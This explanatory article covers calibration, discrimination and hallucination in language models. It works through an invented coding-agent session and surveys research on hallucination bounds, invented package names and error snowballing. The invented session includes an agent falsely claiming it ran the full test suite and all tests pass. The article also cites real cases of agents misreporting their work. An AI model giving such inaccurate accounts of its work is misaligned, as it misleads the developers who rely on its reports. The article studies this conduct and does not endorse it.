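# Why one AI tool can be right and wrong in the same session, and why its confidence does not show which

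## What calibration is, shown on one coding session

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which gives a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and answer questions, which gives the kind of assistant most people know. A coding agent is such a model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. The software keeps a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, its commands and their results.

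Language models give users correct and incorrect statements in the same confident tone. When a model presents a plausible false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. How often a model is right is a separate question from whether its confidence shows which statements are right. Weather forecasters developed most of the tools for answering the second question long before language models existed.

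### An invented session

The following session is invented. An online shop's nightly sales report leaves out orders placed late in the evening, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause. Over half an hour, the agent makes 20 checkable claims, of which 16 are true and 4 are false.

The most valuable true claim is the diagnosis that the report's code compares order times in universal time with a cut-off in local time, so the report leaves out orders from the last hours of the day. The agent worked this out from three files, which might have taken the developer an afternoon. The other 15 true claims are about smaller things, such as which function builds the report, which database table holds the orders, and what the edit changed.

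Four of the agent's claims are false. It recommends an option in the project's date library that would prevent such bugs, but no such option exists. It names the wrong version of the library as the one that changed the default time zone. It writes that the server reads its configuration file only at start-up, but the server rereads it every hour. Finally, it writes, "I ran the full test suite and all tests pass." The transcript shows that it ran one of the nine test files, and two tests in the other files fail.

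None of the 20 claims comes with a "probably". Real sessions mix good work and false statements in much the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place, and reported "Done." In another, an agent correctly created four to-do files but reported that the list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10.

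### Four ways to score confidence

Tone is hard to score, so suppose the agent attaches a probability to each claim, called its stated confidence. Researchers can also calculate confidence from the token probabilities the model computes as it writes. The arithmetic below is the same for both.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

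$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks correct claims above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the numbers, not on whether they are accurate as probabilities.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ claims into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

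$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, a high ECE can come from too much confidence or too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, they found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law-school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia.

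The Brier score takes each claim separately. With $p_i$ for the confidence in claim $i$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Discrimination has a separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each possible pair of one true and one false claim scores a point if the true claim has the higher confidence, half a point if they tie, and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the total points divided by the number of pairs. A score of 1 means that every true claim ranks above every false one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means that false claims tend to have the higher confidence.

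### Three versions of the session

Suppose the 20 claims stay the same and only the agent's confidence changes. In the first version, the agent puts 95% on every claim, which fairly reflects its tone. In the second, it puts 80% on every claim. In the third, it puts 99% on each true claim and 10% on each false one.

| Confidence | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every claim | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
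| 80% on every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 99% on true claims, 10% on false | 0.028 | +0.012 | about 0.002 | 1 |

If every claim has a confidence of 0.95, all 20 claims fall into one group. Its accuracy is 16/20 = 0.80, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825, and nearly all of it comes from the four false claims. The 16 × 4 = 64 pairs of a true and a false claim are all ties, which count as half a point each, for a total of 32 points out of 64.

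If the tool's stated confidence is 80% every time, the gap between confidence and accuracy disappears and the ECE is zero. The Brier score falls only a little, to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The 64 pairs are still ties.

In the last version, the 16 true claims form one group with a gap of 0.01 and the four false ones form another with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028. The agent is slightly underconfident in the true claims and somewhat overconfident in the false ones. These errors partly cancel in the overconfidence figure, so it is lower than the ECE. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.00208, and the true claim has the higher confidence in all 64 pairs of a true and a false claim.

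The version that gives every claim 80% has the best ECE of the three. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show the developer that the library option deserves a second look and the diagnosis does not. A developer with time to check five of the 20 claims could only pick at random, and would expect to catch one of the four false ones. The 99%/10% version has a worse ECE, but the developer could find all four by checking the claims rated 10%.

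### Why perfect calibration can be useless

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the Brier score, works through ten forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Brier noted that a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another gets the best available score by giving a 30% chance of rain every time. That scores 0.21 on today's scale, against 0.095 for the actual forecasts; the paper's original scale doubles these values. Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster moves toward 0% or 100%.

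The same logic explains why stating 80% scores better than stating 95% in the coding session. If each claim has a probability $q$ of being true and the agent states $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p = q$. An agent that cannot tell its claims apart does best by stating its overall success rate for each one. The Brier score therefore rewards honest probabilities, even when the agent gives the same probability for all 20 claims.

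*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6. The paper extends the point to words. If a model hedges every answer to the same degree, the hedging doesn't help its user tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it fits the overall error rate. A calibrated model can also have low accuracy. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence on each, with an ECE near zero and an AUROC at chance.

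The Brier score picks up both properties, and one can take it apart to see how much each contributes. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three terms, which *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) sets out for language models:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

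The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 here whatever confidence the agent states. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, is how much accuracy varies between claims with different confidence. With 95% on every claim, the sum is 0.0225 + 0.16 − 0 = 0.1825. With 80% on every claim, it is 0 + 0.16 − 0 = 0.16. For the 99%/10% version, it is 0.00208 + 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.00208. Going from 95% to 80% removes only the small calibration term, and the much larger improvement in the 99%/10% version comes entirely from resolution.

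Most real signals fall between a constant and the 99%/10% version. Suppose the agent puts 90% on ten claims, of which nine are true, and 70% on the other ten, of which seven are true. There are again 16 true claims and four false ones, and the ECE is again zero. The AUROC is now 42/64, or about 0.66, and the Brier score is 0.15. A developer who checked five of the 70% claims would expect to find 1.5 false ones on average, compared with one if the five were picked at random from all 20. That is better, but still few for the effort.

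Measurements show differences of this kind. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, are statistically indistinguishable. Yet the signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour has more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence. The pooled figures use somewhat different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than the pattern. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a detector for conflicts over facts that change with time had an ECE below 0.02, but its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 depending on the model. The conflicts were rare, and a detector that assigns a low probability to everything will look well calibrated on rare events.

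When discrimination is weak, even a well-calibrated model has to withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### What recalibration can repair

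Recalibration means rescaling existing confidence scores to match observed accuracy. Someone collects claims with known outcomes, fits a curve from raw confidence to the share that turned out true, and applies the curve to new claims. Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of curve. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers. Temperature scaling has only one, and they found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never falls.

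In the coding session, recalibration turns 95% everywhere into 80% everywhere. The ECE drops from 0.15 to zero and the AUROC stays at 0.5, because no curve can map one number to two different ones. The general rule, as Grimbly states it, is that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, however elaborate it is. Every claim keeps its place in the ranking. (A staircase can also merge neighbouring scores into ties, but it cannot swap their order.)

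In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review finished code changes and estimate the chance that each one was correct. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC of the estimates was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance (0.5). After rescaling, the average estimate would be about right, but the estimates would still give a reviewer little help in deciding which changes to check first.

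Grimbly tested how many questions a model could answer if it answered only when it was safe to. It measured the share of multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages that a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. On the main benchmark, the share was 7.6%. Platt scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in the African languages but did not change the share.

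The reverse problem, good ranking with bad probabilities, is much easier to fix. If the agent puts 99% on the 16 true claims and 98% on the four false ones, it is nearly certain of four falsehoods, but it ranks every true claim above every false one. A steep enough correction curve, fitted to enough past claims, could push the 99% up and the 98% down to near zero. A biased forecast that ranks well may only need calibrating. For this reason, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to scoring forecasts, treats the curve behind AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness. A user choosing between a tool with good calibration and one with good discrimination is usually better off with the second, if there are enough checked claims to fit a correction curve.

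The one way around the rule is to use information that the confidence score does not contain. If past sessions show that the agent is usually right about code it has just read and often wrong about library options, the developer can apply a different correction to each kind of claim, which changes the ranking. But the improvement comes from knowing the kind of claim, and the developer could get it even if the agent gave no confidence scores.

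All of these scores also require many claims that someone has already checked. If each claim of a perfectly calibrated agent had an independent 80% chance of being true, a sample of 20 would still show an ECE of about 0.07 on average, because the number of true claims varies around 16. ECE also depends on how the claims are grouped. In the 99%/98% example, it is 0.188 if all the claims go into one group and 0.204 if the two levels are kept separate. Grimbly uses groups with equal numbers of answers, because groups that cover equal ranges of confidence give biased results when samples are small or confidence levels cluster. A small difference in ECE between two tools is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

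### Being wrong, being too sure and misreporting

It helps to separate three faults in a session like this one, because they have different tests and remedies. People tend to call all of them "hallucination".

A claim is wrong when it does not match the world. The library option does not exist, so the claim that it does is wrong at any level of confidence. Accuracy, the share of claims that are right, is 80% in every version of the session. Explaining why a model that gets the diagnosis right would invent an option requires looking at how it learns facts.

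Overconfidence means that confidence exceeds accuracy across a set of claims. One false claim made at 95% confidence does not establish it, because a calibrated agent is wrong on one in 20 such claims. Four false claims out of 20 would start to suggest it. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older image-recognition network with a much deeper one. The deeper network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

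Yona and colleagues would use the word "hallucination" only for errors that lack appropriate qualification. By that definition, the 99%/10% version of the session contains four errors and no hallucinations, because each false claim comes with a plain warning.

Misreporting is a mismatch between what an agent writes about its own work and what it did. "I ran the full test suite" is false because the transcript shows that the agent ran only one test file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call such a report an overclaim, a definition that can be applied without judging the agent's intent or the quality of its work. If the two failing tests had passed, "all tests pass" would have been true, but the agent would still have reported a run that never happened. If the agent had run every test and reported the two failures,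 the fix would have been just as incomplete, but the report would have been accurate.

Comparing the false test report with the log is enough to show that it was an overclaim, but calling it a lie would also require evidence about what the model believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to get such evidence by drawing out a model's belief separately and comparing it with what the model states under pressure. It scores accuracy by whether the belief matches the truth, and honesty by whether the statement matches the belief. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which is some reason to expect that better knowledge alone will not fix misreporting.

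To check the library option, the developer has to look outside the session, in the library's documentation. Better-calibrated confidence might help the developer decide whether to check. For the test report, the agent had nothing to estimate, because the evidence was already in its own record when it wrote the sentence. The developer can check the report by reading the list of commands.

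## Why the same model knows some facts and invents others

A base model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Some facts appear in its training text thousands of times, others once or never. Grammar, spelling and common kinds of bug follow patterns, so a model can handle cases it has never seen, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's.

The agent in the hypothetical coding session had good grounds for its diagnosis. Programmers have written about mix-ups between local and universal time for decades, and the agent had read the three files involved. The name of an option in one particular date library is much more like a person's birthday, an arbitrary detail that may appear in few texts.

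*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this difference in a theorem about how often a base model must produce falsehoods. A revised version appeared in *Nature* the following spring.

### From judging texts to writing them

The theorem starts with the task of deciding whether a plausible text is valid, which looks easier than writing. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test items come from the training text, which the theorem assumes is error-free. The other half are falsehoods picked at random. For birthdays, a false item would be a person's name with one of the 364 wrong dates.

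Any language model can take this test without further training, because it gives a probability to every text. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible falsehoods. If the model gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, its verdict is "valid", and otherwise "error". Write $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ for the share of test items it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ for the share of falsehoods in the text it writes. Then

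$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text it learned from, and pretraining tends to make it small. As a rule of thumb, when both terms are small, a base model writes falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges them.

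The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test, in which each falsehood is $1/(2|E|)$ of the items. If the model wrongly passes a falsehood as valid, it has given that falsehood a probability above $1/|E|$, so it writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The opposite mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share $b$ of the training text, and so $b/2$ of the test. If $\delta$ is small, texts below the threshold also make up about $b$ of the model's output. There are only $|V|$ valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together those below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output. The rest of the output below the threshold is false. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

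A single birthday shows how the terms work. Suppose that text about a certain person always gives the right date, and that "I don't know" also counts as valid, so that $|V| = 2$ and $|E| = 364$. Four imaginary models answer the question:

| What the model answers | Is-It-Valid mistakes | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
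| Always the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |
| Always the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | none | 100% |

The model in the top row has learned how people write birthdays but not this person's birthday. It gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects the true date along with the false ones. The bound is then nearly exact. The model that always answers "I don't know" has learned no more about the birthday, but it makes no errors. The bound allows this only because the model's $\delta$ is as large as it can be. A large $\delta$ makes it possible to avoid errors but does not guarantee it, since the model in the last row has an equally large $\delta$ and gets every answer wrong.

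The bound holds for any model fitted to a body of text, whatever its architecture and whether or not it writes one word at a time. It rests on the simplifying assumption that the number of plausible texts is finite, and it counts a long answer with one false detail as an error just like one that is false throughout. The version of the theorem that includes questions also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where the training text contains mistakes or users ask other kinds of questions, so the result serves as a minimum. That minimum is weak when few wrong answers exist. On a true-or-false question, $|V|/|E|$ is at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative, and multiple-choice questions need a separate theorem.

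### What calibration means in the theorem

Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often a model writes any of the texts to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and how often those texts occur in the kind of text it learned from. This is unrelated to the confidence a model states, so a model with a $\delta$ of zero could add "I am certain" to every falsehood, and one with a large $\delta$ could state accurate percentages.

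Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because it reduces prediction error. If the model generated high-probability texts too rarely or too often, scaling all their probabilities by one common factor would reduce that error further. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such improvement remains.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), defines calibration over pieces of information rather than tokens, because a model can word the same fact in many ways. Kalai and Vempala point out that old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, have well-calibrated token probabilities but mostly write gibberish.

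### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the theorem gives an approximate minimum error rate based on the singleton rate, which one could in principle count. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

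The number of facts a model has seen only once helps predict its errors because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The link is an estimator that Alan Turing devised for how much of a population a sample has missed. If one in five birthdays in a large sample belongs to a person who appears nowhere else in it, roughly one in five of the next birthdays will belong to someone new, and the model can only guess at those. The theorem therefore predicts errors on birthdays the model never saw, not on those it saw once, all of which it may have memorised.

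The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99% for $N$ training examples, where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 15% minus $\delta$ for ten million examples and about 19% minus $\delta$ for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some learning method achieves an error rate only slightly above the singleton rate while keeping $\delta$ at zero, so the minimum error rate for calibrated models can't be much higher than the singleton rate.

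A fact can appear only once in a model's training text, even when that text covers a large part of the web. Kalai and Vempala explain that developers deliberately remove duplicates, and that in many natural collections the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings contain many such facts.

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It guessed a different date on each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

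The theorem is better supported as mathematics than as a description of real models. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites a later empirical study as largely confirming the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration. It also discusses invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations but which the singleton rate does not explain. Authors advertise their publications, so a typical article or book appears on home pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, and the singleton rate for titles should therefore be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

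### Why errors are inevitable only for base models

Neither paper claims that all language models must hallucinate, although the earlier one's title suggests it. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a table of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text poorly, so its $\delta$ is large. They conclude that a model must err if it imitates its training text well, and that further training can make it stop being a good imitation. They accept that a well-behaved assistant "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain in finished assistants largely to tests that reward guessing.

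Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue instead that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's answer on the second, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. They add that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so a model that always answers this question must be wrong infinitely often.

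The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Mohsin and colleagues show that no model can answer every question correctly, but their models must give one of the permitted answers, which are only yes and no in the proof about stopping programs. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, and the argument does not work when a model can give that answer. The proof by listing also gives no error rate, so it would hold even for a model that failed on one absurd input in a trillion. The singleton argument is more informative for someone deciding whether to trust a library option, because it predicts which kinds of facts a model will get wrong.

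### Errors that more data would not fix

Some errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter, checked each one and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, the difference comes from how each works through the problem.

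A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but both end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike. For questions with $C$ options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate is at least $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model of its type can reach. Here $C$ is 2 and that lowest rate is one half, so a trigram model gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on.

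Unfamiliar inputs cause another kind of error. Some models give the wrong answer when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, probably because their training text rarely contains the question in that form. Kalai and Vempala mention requests that have no true answer, such as one for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". A developer who asks which option in a library prevents a certain bug may be making such a request without knowing it. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text, including popular misconceptions, though later training removes some of these.

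In this scheme, the false claims in the coding session have different causes. Which version of the library changed its default time zone is an arbitrary fact that may appear in one list of changes and nowhere else. The claim about the server was a reasonable inference, since many servers do read their configuration only at start-up, but it was wrong for this shop. Public text would not have supplied the right answer about the server, but the project's own files would have.

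### Internal features for known and unknown names

The statistics do not show what happens inside a model when it answers about something it does not know. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, investigates this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to a recognisable concept, strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces an answer.

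When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it declined to answer. The tracing suggested that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. To test this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Michael Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess.

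The model can make the same mistake without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They explain that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not recall a specific paper of his. The model can recognise a name without knowing the requested detail, and the mechanism seems to respond mostly to the name.

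Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features in smaller open models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using the names of films, cities, songs and athletes. They had located the features in the base model, but strengthening the one for known names made a chat model invent details about things it did not know, and strengthening the one for unknown names made it refuse to answer. This fits the theorem's division between base model and later training rather well: a base model already separates familiar from unfamiliar names while it imitates text, and later training attaches a refusal to that distinction.

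In code, such a misfire would look just like the invented option. The date library is popular and its name is familiar, so the model would answer even though it had not learned of any option that does the task. Applying the finding to code is an extrapolation, because the questions in both studies were about people and other well-known entities. The Anthropic group also reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

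### Invented packages

Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish under a name in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Package names are a convenient way to test whether a model invents things, because a name is either in the registry or not.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models invent the names of software packages. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Some of the tasks were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. The models date from mid-2023 to mid-2024, so these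 widely quoted rates describe tools that few people still use.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He collected 199,840 responses in April 2026 and later checked every suspicious name against the live registries twice, using two methods each time. Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions, about the same rate as the best commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, scored 4.8% and no longer showed the disadvantage open models had before. Within Anthropic's family, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

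These rates apply to models answering from memory. Churilov did not test coding agents, which usually get an error message when they try to install an invented package and can then correct themselves. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

Coding models invent names far more often on some tasks than on others, which an average rate does not show. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. The rate of invention was between 0 and 10% on routine coding, and between 40% and 73% on prompts designed to draw out invented names. Models also seem to do worse in less widely used programming languages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a small DeepSeek coding model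 invented 35.6% of its packages in Python and 49.1% in Rust. A version about five times as large invented only 12.6% in Python, but still 44.8% in Rust. One possible reason is that the training text contains little Rust, so a larger model has little more to learn from it.

Counting errors may explain part of the Rust problem. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, and could not find 22% of the packages that the generated code referred to. But 45% of those cases were real parts of Rust's standard library that the model had referred to incorrectly. Several of the most frequent "inventions", such as "thashset" and "tu32", look like ordinary Rust names with a stray letter added by the researchers' software. Churilov found a milder counting problem in his own earlier versions, which had counted correct import statements as inventions when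 a package's name differed from the name programmers use in code. Correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### Why different models invent the same names

If models invented package names by guessing blindly, as DeepSeek did with its three birthdays, different models would rarely invent the same name. Most invented names fit this pattern. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names in their study came from only one model each. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in his data, yet they made up 42% of all mentions of invented names.

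Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same package names. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and the models learn from the same posts. Models also apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. About half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by one character. Package names therefore combine the causes above, because they are partly arbitrary facts and partly patterns that mislead. A developer who asks a second company's model to confirm a package name may get the same mistake again.

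Asking the model to check itself also helps little. Zheng and colleagues told three open models to verify each package's exact name and, if they judged it to be invented, to try again up to three times. The share of names that could not be found fell by two to three percentage points, from about 20%. Giving the models a list of relevant real packages helped even less, and with one model the rate rose slightly.

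Attackers can also register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting. Within about six months, real packages had appeared under 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, and at least one contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. A successful installation therefore does not prove that the model remembered the package correctly.

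Options and functions inside a package are harder to study than package names, because no central registry lists them all. The same reasoning applies to them even more strongly, because a popular package may have hundreds of options, most of which people seldom write about, and their names follow conventions that make a false one easy to make up.

### How an early error shapes the rest of a session

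A model chooses each token based on everything in its context, which is the text of the session so far, including its own earlier statements. A guess looks the same as a sentence the agent copied from a file, unless something in the text marks it as a guess.

Zhang, Press and colleagues measured the effect within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They used questions that models of the time tended to answer with an immediate yes or no, such as whether a certain number is prime. After giving a wrong answer, the model went on to justify it. In one case it said 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When shown their own false justifications in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could tell that most of these statements were false, but had still written them to fit the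 answer they had already given.

A more recent experiment comes closer to a long coding session. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any decline in accuracy over time must come from carrying out the steps. To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of length, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the same later turn. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reasoned step by step before each answer largely did not.

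This makes long sessions riskier than they would be if errors were independent. Even with independent errors, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If a mistake also makes further mistakes more likely, errors cluster, and one known error is a reason to trust the rest of the session less.

An error can spread further when nothing in the session contradicts it. If the agent in the online shop runs code that uses its invented library option, the program will probably stop with an error message, which then becomes part of the context. But nothing contradicts the claim that the server reads its configuration only at start-up. The agent may recommend a restart after every change, write that advice into the project's documentation, and read it there in the next session as an established fact.

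## How well a model's own signals of doubt separate right from wrong

A model can word a guess and a fact the same way even when different computations produced them, as the features for known and unknown names show. If users could see such a signal, the developer in the coding session could check the library option without also checking the diagnosis.

Researchers look for signs of doubt in the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, the confidence a model states, the agreement among its repeated answers, and its internal activity. Discrimination, or how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, matters most here because recalibration cannot provide it.

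### Token probability

The model computes token probabilities anyway, so recording them costs almost nothing. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a question $x$, the simplest score is the average:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Some scores use only the least likely tokens. Others use entropy, $-\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$, where $v$ runs over every token that could come next. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and rises as the model spreads probability over more tokens.

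Chat users rarely see these numbers, and researchers can't always get them either. Michael and colleagues could collect them for only the top five tokens at each step from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they got nothing usable for o3 or the DeepSeek models.

Token probability separates right from wrong fairly well on short factual answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A score based on the answer's first token had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.700 for stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found a similar contrast on 2,487 exam questions. The models consistently stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often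 for right answers.

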